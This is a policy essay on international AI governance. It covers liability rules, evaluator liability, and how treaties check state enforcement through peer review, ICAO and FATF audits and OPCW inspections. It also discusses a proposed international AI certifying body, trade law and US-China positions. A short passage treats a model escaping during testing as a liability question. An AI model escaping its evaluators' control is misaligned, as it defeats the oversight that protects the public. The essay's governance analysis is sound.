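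American courts have let regulatory approval block lawsuits over some products but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the federal regulator's full review before sale. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a woman who had lost an arm to sue a drug company even though the regulator had approved the drug's label. The approach in *Wyeth* suits AI better because AI safety tests are less reliable than tests of medical devices, and developers learn about new problems before officials do.

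Aguirre proposes a different kind of safe harbour. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, while developers of more limited and controllable systems would get protection. This rewards companies for building less dangerous systems rather than for completing paperwork, but courts would need a workable test for whether a system is controllable. For the most capable models, a developer's compliance could reasonably reduce its insurance premiums and protect it from punitive damages, but it should not reduce what victims receive.

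### When an evaluator gets it wrong

If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability that a competent one would have found, the developer could sue the evaluator for breach of contract, but it is much less certain that victims could sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York court refused to hold accountants liable to a lender for ordinary carelessness, because almost anyone might rely on a set of accounts and the claims could be endless. European courts later disagreed over TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the maker of the faulty PIP breast implants. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, while French appeal courts found the certifier negligent in 2021.

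A nonprofit evaluator with a few dozen staff could not get insurance against unlimited claims and would probably stop testing frontier models. But without any liability, a careless evaluator would risk only its reputation and accreditation. As a compromise, Germany caps the liability of a listed company's financial auditor at €16 million for ordinary carelessness, but the cap does not apply if the auditor was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. A similar rule would suit AI evaluators, with a cap low enough for a small organisation to get insurance.

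Evaluators can also cause an accident if a model escapes during a test. Under the Paris Convention, a written contract can transfer liability for nuclear material in transit from one operator to another. AI developers should not be able to transfer their liability to evaluators in this way, because a company worth hundreds of billions could then have a nonprofit run its most dangerous tests, leaving victims with a claim against an organisation that could not pay.

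## Checking that states enforce, and what follows when they do not

A government can pass good laws on licensing, evaluators and liability and then enforce none of them. It may want to protect a national champion, or its regulator may have too few staff. Other governments would need to notice this before an accident, and to respond in a way the negligent government cared about. Existing treaties and international bodies check states in three ways.

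| | Peer review | Audit of the state's oversight | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Nuclear plant safety (CNS) | Aviation, shipping, money laundering | Chemical weapons (CWC), nuclear material (IAEA) |
| What the checkers examine | The state's report on itself | Its laws, its authorities and how well they work | Plants, laboratories and materials |
| Who sees the result | Other parties, with a public summary | The public, for the most serious failings | The organisation and its member governments |
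| What can follow | Criticism | Lost flights, delayed ships, costlier banking | Loss of voting rights, or referral to the UN Security Council |

### Review by other governments

Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety send one another written questions about their reports, then discuss the reports in confidence at review meetings. A party that answers badly is embarrassed in front of fellow regulators but faces no penalty.

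The parties are supposed to meet at least every three years. They met in 2017, but the pandemic disrupted the next meeting, and they did not hold another full review until 2023. In April 2011, a few weeks after the Fukushima accident began, 61 of the 72 parties took part, so 11 missed what was probably the most important review in the convention's history. Japan had been through four reviews by then, and its regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

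A similar review for AI would be cheap, and officials can be frank about failures when their remarks stay private. Such a review might work well for comparing methods of incident reporting. But foreign officials would mostly see what a government chose to write down, and no government would report that it was letting a favoured developer skip its tests.

### Audits that other countries act on

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation. If its auditors find that a state cannot properly oversee its airlines, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern". ICAO has no power to ground an aircraft, though other governments do.

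ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how its aviation authority certified airlines. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea had blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published its concern in June, and in December the US downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the US. Thailand set up a new authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, but the US did not restore the rating until April 2025.

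Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Audits can't have caused most of this drop, since aircraft and navigation improved enormously and ICAO's audit programme only began in the 1990s. The Thai case is better evidence that audits change what governments do.

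The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, assesses whether countries follow its 40 recommendations and whether their systems achieve 11 practical outcomes. It publishes the evaluations and puts countries with weak systems on a grey or black list. Banks then check transactions with those countries more closely. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in an IMF working paper (2021) that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The United Arab Emirates spent just under two years on the grey list and was removed in February 2024 after making reforms.

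The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to Trager and colleagues, though they admit that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. FATF has found that countries are much better at passing the laws than at making them work, so an audit of how states enforce AI standards would miss the main problem if it only checked statutes.

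The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has conducted compulsory audits of its members since 2016, auditing each about once every seven years. It has no enforcement powers, but foreign ports can detain or refuse entry to ships from a state that falls short of IMO standards.

An auditor of AI oversight could ask how many licence applications the national authority had refused, whether its staff could interpret a cyberattack evaluation, and what it did after the last bad evaluation result. Because the auditor wouldn't need a copy of any model, a government could keep foreigners away from its companies' secrets, which makes an audit easier to accept than an inspection. But if the authority and a developer colluded, they might well deceive the auditor.

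### Inspectors at the site

Inspectors can compare a state's declarations with what they find on site. The OPCW planned 200 inspections of civil chemical sites in 2025, down from an earlier 241 a year. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so at the 2025 rate the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, although inspectors visit riskier sites more often. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

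The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council, and it has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Inspectors had visited Iraq regularly before the 1991 Gulf War but missed its secret weapons programme, mainly because they went only to places Iraq had declared. The IAEA did detect North Korea's false declarations, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

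The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, so that inspectors can reach undeclared sites. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No party had requested one up to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none is known to have done so since. Many governments have also neglected the preparations. Of the 193 parties, 51 had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

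No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though there have been opportunities. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. Governments probably hold back because, if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. They have preferred special missions negotiated case by case, or milder steps. In March 2026, for example, France and other parties submitted a joint request for clarification, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records.

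Syria shows how slowly penalties can follow. It joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, but the other parties did not suspend its voting rights until 2021. This was the first such sanction against any member, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The parties restored the rights in July 2026, after a new government had begun to cooperate. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) reports that 66 states sponsored the decision. In January, OPCW staff had visited a Syrian military base that held undeclared items (OPCW, 2026). A UN official said that more than a hundred undeclared sites may have been involved in the old programme, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), so a decade of inspections had left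 much of it unexamined.

Large states have less reason to fear penalties for breaking the rules. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* reports that Ukraine has alleged more than 10,000 breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia denies using chemical weapons. Russia lost its seat on the council in a 2023 election but has kept its vote as a party to the convention.

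The convention's challenge inspection would be too slow for an AI treaty to copy unchanged. A state can keep inspectors outside the suspected site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. A nerve-agent plant is hard to clean in that time, but a data centre could delete its logs in minutes, so inspectors would need equipment in place beforehand. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start straight away by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. AI inspectors would also have far fewer sites to cover. Belfield expected international oversight to focus on the five to ten largest companies, which is few enough for inspectors to be there permanently.

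### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or models, relying mainly on audits. To qualify, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. The country might, for instance, license developers, training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

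Certified states would pass laws against importing products that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and against exporting advanced chips to those countries. In the strongest version of the proposal, a state would have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Countries normally leave enforcement to each other, because punishing an offender means losing trade and they benefit even if another country does it. Under this rule, a country that left enforcement to others would lose market access.

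An imaginary country has several large data centres and one frontier developer, which earns most of its money abroad. Auditors find that the country's law is excellent, but its authority has six staff, has approved every application within a week and has never visited a data centre. The IAIO gives the government six months to fix this. The government hires only two more people, so the IAIO withdraws the country's certificate and publishes the reasons.

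Regulators in certified countries now bar the developer's models from sale. A German carmaker that uses one in its vehicles has to replace it. Chip suppliers stop deliveries, and foreign companies leave the country's data centres because they could no longer sell models trained there. A neighbouring government that keeps buying from the developer fails its next audit. The developer, which may have done nothing wrong, has a strong reason to demand a better regulator. To get the certificate back, its government would have to hire inspectors, review the old licences and pass a new audit. Thailand's experience suggests that this could take years.

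The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but anyone with an internet connection can use a model in another country, and nobody can tell by looking at a car which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues suggest tracing AI through supply chains, as certifiers do with timber from well-managed forests. Starting with sales of models and cloud services, and with products that contain a model, would be more practical, because the makers of those products know where the model came from.

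### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid discrimination between trading partners, but they allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect well-designed controls to pass this test. That seems right for a ban on untested models, but a ban on every product that an uncertified model helped design would probably fail, because an importing state could test the product instead.

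The closest precedent is a US ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but ruled against how the US had pursued it. The US had required every country to adopt essentially the US programme, given rejected countries no proper hearing, and negotiated seriously with only some countries. After the US changed its procedures, the judges upheld the ban in 2001. An IAIO would therefore need to accept different laws that worked equally well, hear a country before rejecting it, and offer every country the same terms.

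Trade treaties also contain national security exceptions, which Trager and colleagues cite in support. These exceptions offer less protection than they appear to, because in 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review a state's use of the main one, which requires a war or other emergency in international relations. The US rejects that view. The WTO's appeal body stopped working the same year because the US had blocked new appointments, so a state that loses a case can now often prevent a final ruling by appealing. This makes it harder to overturn AI trade restrictions, but also harder for a small country to challenge unfair ones.

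### If a leading AI power stays out

If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada set up the IAIO and the US did not join, they would have to stop buying from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft or lose their own certificates. Their hospitals and banks would suffer before the American companies changed anything, and the US government could respond with tariffs or restrict access to the Nvidia chips they all depend on.

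European governments would have some power of their own through the AI chip supply chain. Belfield notes that only one to three companies handle each of many steps in that chain, which makes it more concentrated than the supply of any controlled nuclear good he compares it with. One of these companies, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But European governments would be very unlikely to use that power against the US over a safety audit.

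China would be difficult for other reasons. American controls already keep the best chips from it, so threatening to withhold them would add little. Chinese companies also have a huge market at home, and some publish their models' weights, which people abroad can download regardless of any import ban.

The trade penalty would therefore work best on middle-sized countries and worst on the two that host most frontier developers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that if a few key markets left, they could set off a cascade of exits. One response would be to let an American company keep its access to certified markets by accepting international monitoring directly. Other governments would at least learn something about its models, but the American government would have less reason to join if its companies could keep their access without it.

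### Which treaties achieve what they intend

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties' effects. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

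Researchers found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment and other subjects mostly did not. They also looked at features that negotiators can choose, and only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make these other treaties more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, likewise advises policymakers to include enforcement mechanisms.

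Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance are the most likely to succeed. That goes slightly further than the finding. Members of a trade treaty get something they want, since exporters gain when tariffs fall, whereas members of a safety treaty with a trade penalty accept one burden and risk another. The result on enforcement mechanisms is more relevant, but countries that agree to strong enforcement may be the ones that already intended to comply, and no statistical method can completely rule this out. The 224 evaluations also cover only a small part of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

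Even so, the study is evidence against relying on peer review alone in an AI treaty. It also found that effective treaties seem to work more through social pressure and shared norms than through longer-term legal processes. This is consistent with experience in aviation and money laundering, where governments change their behaviour because others publish a bad result and act on it, not because a court orders them to.

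### Moving to a country that does not check

Shipowners have chosen their regulators for about a century. A ship is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and many countries will register a ship that never visits them. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage.

In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled over 200,000 tonnes of oil. European governments decided to stop relying on flag states, and since 1982 they have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports. They now publish white, grey and black lists of flags based on the results. Ships from a blacklisted flag get more inspections, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now do fairly well in these inspections, because shipowners would leave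 a flag that caused delays.

A developer could change its country of incorporation almost as easily as a ship changes its flag, though moving its researchers and data centres would be much harder. A rule could have each country test any powerful model sold there, wherever the developer is registered, much as ports inspect foreign ships. That would remove most of the commercial benefit of moving to a lax country.

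Ports can't inspect ships that never enter them. Tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have moved to registries such as Gabon's, and some sail under flags that no country has authorized them to use, because their buyers don't care how the ships are registered. Testing AI models at the point of sale, like the EU's AI Act, misses developers that sell only elsewhere or use their models internally. In those cases, restrictions on chips would be the main form of pressure.

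### States without a regulator of their own

Many countries have no frontier developer but have or want data centres. A full AI regulator would cost them more than it was worth. Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor companies for any government that asked. IAIO staff would do the technical work, so the government would not have to pay to build a technical agency and keep it up to date. The government would still impose penalties on companies under its own law.

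This kind of help has a good precedent. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US trained its officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the safety concern.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that the IAIO could certify countries more cheaply if they used its monitoring service. This would create a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would be assessing its own monitoring. Outside experts should audit those countries, or at least a separate part of the IAIO whose staff do not answer to the monitors.

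Small states also have to keep up with a growing number of agreements. The National lists three that the United Arab Emirates has joined, on securing AI supply chains, protecting children from untested models, and promoting trustworthy AI. If each agreement had its own audit, a ministry with three AI specialists could spend most of the year filling in questionnaires. ICAO, the IMO and FATF each run one recognised system in their field, and AI would need the same.

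### The American and Chinese positions

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and neither is known to have offered to accept foreign auditors or inspectors. Trump said at the summit that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Afterwards he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He may see the two statements as consistent if he means rules agreed between the two governments, without an international body.

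Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's statement endorses cooperation more warmly than Trump's, but it includes no commitment that anyone could check. A few days before the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

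The summit's results were modest. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails, without saying what they are. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement includes this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments had agreed in September to set up such a channel. By mid-November the emergency system for reporting serious incidents was still not working, and officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

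Each government also suspects that safety rules would help the other. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that thinks this way will resist any check that might slow its own developers or show a rival how their models work. An incident channel and a shared set of tests are realistic next steps, because neither requires a government to let the other inspect its developers.

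### Starting with a smaller group

Other governments could wait for both powers or begin without them. Trager and colleagues recommend preparing a broad agreement while a smaller group starts work, partly because countries may negotiate more seriously if they know others can go ahead without them. Belfield would also start small, building up from cooperation between allied countries' AI safety institutes.

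History gives them some support. In 1944, governments took little over a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, and the Soviet Union did not join until 1970. The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. But the US was a founding member of both, and access to its airports and banks gave other countries a strong reason to comply. These examples show that a regime can start without one great power, but they are much weaker evidence that it could start without the US.

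The US has been building a smaller group, but its purpose is to secure AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the US's partners in the San Francisco Declaration as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. It adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the members plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience but none on testing models or supervising developers. But the members support cooperation in enforcing their technology controls, so the group could one day help with chip restrictions. China would see a safety regime that grew out of this group as the kind of closed grouping it has already rejected.

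A group without the US and China would regulate very few frontier developers and might settle on standards that neither would later accept. This is the best argument for waiting, and it is a good reason to delay trade penalties but not the other measures. Canada, France, Japan, the UK and the other governments that signed in Paris could already agree on what a competent national authority needs, audit one another, publish the results and share specialists with countries that have none. American companies that sell in those countries would have to deal with the improved authorities whether or not the US joined.

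The group would need to let any country join on the same terms, which would answer part of China's objection and help in a trade dispute. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat another group's rules as an international standard because other countries could join that group only by invitation.
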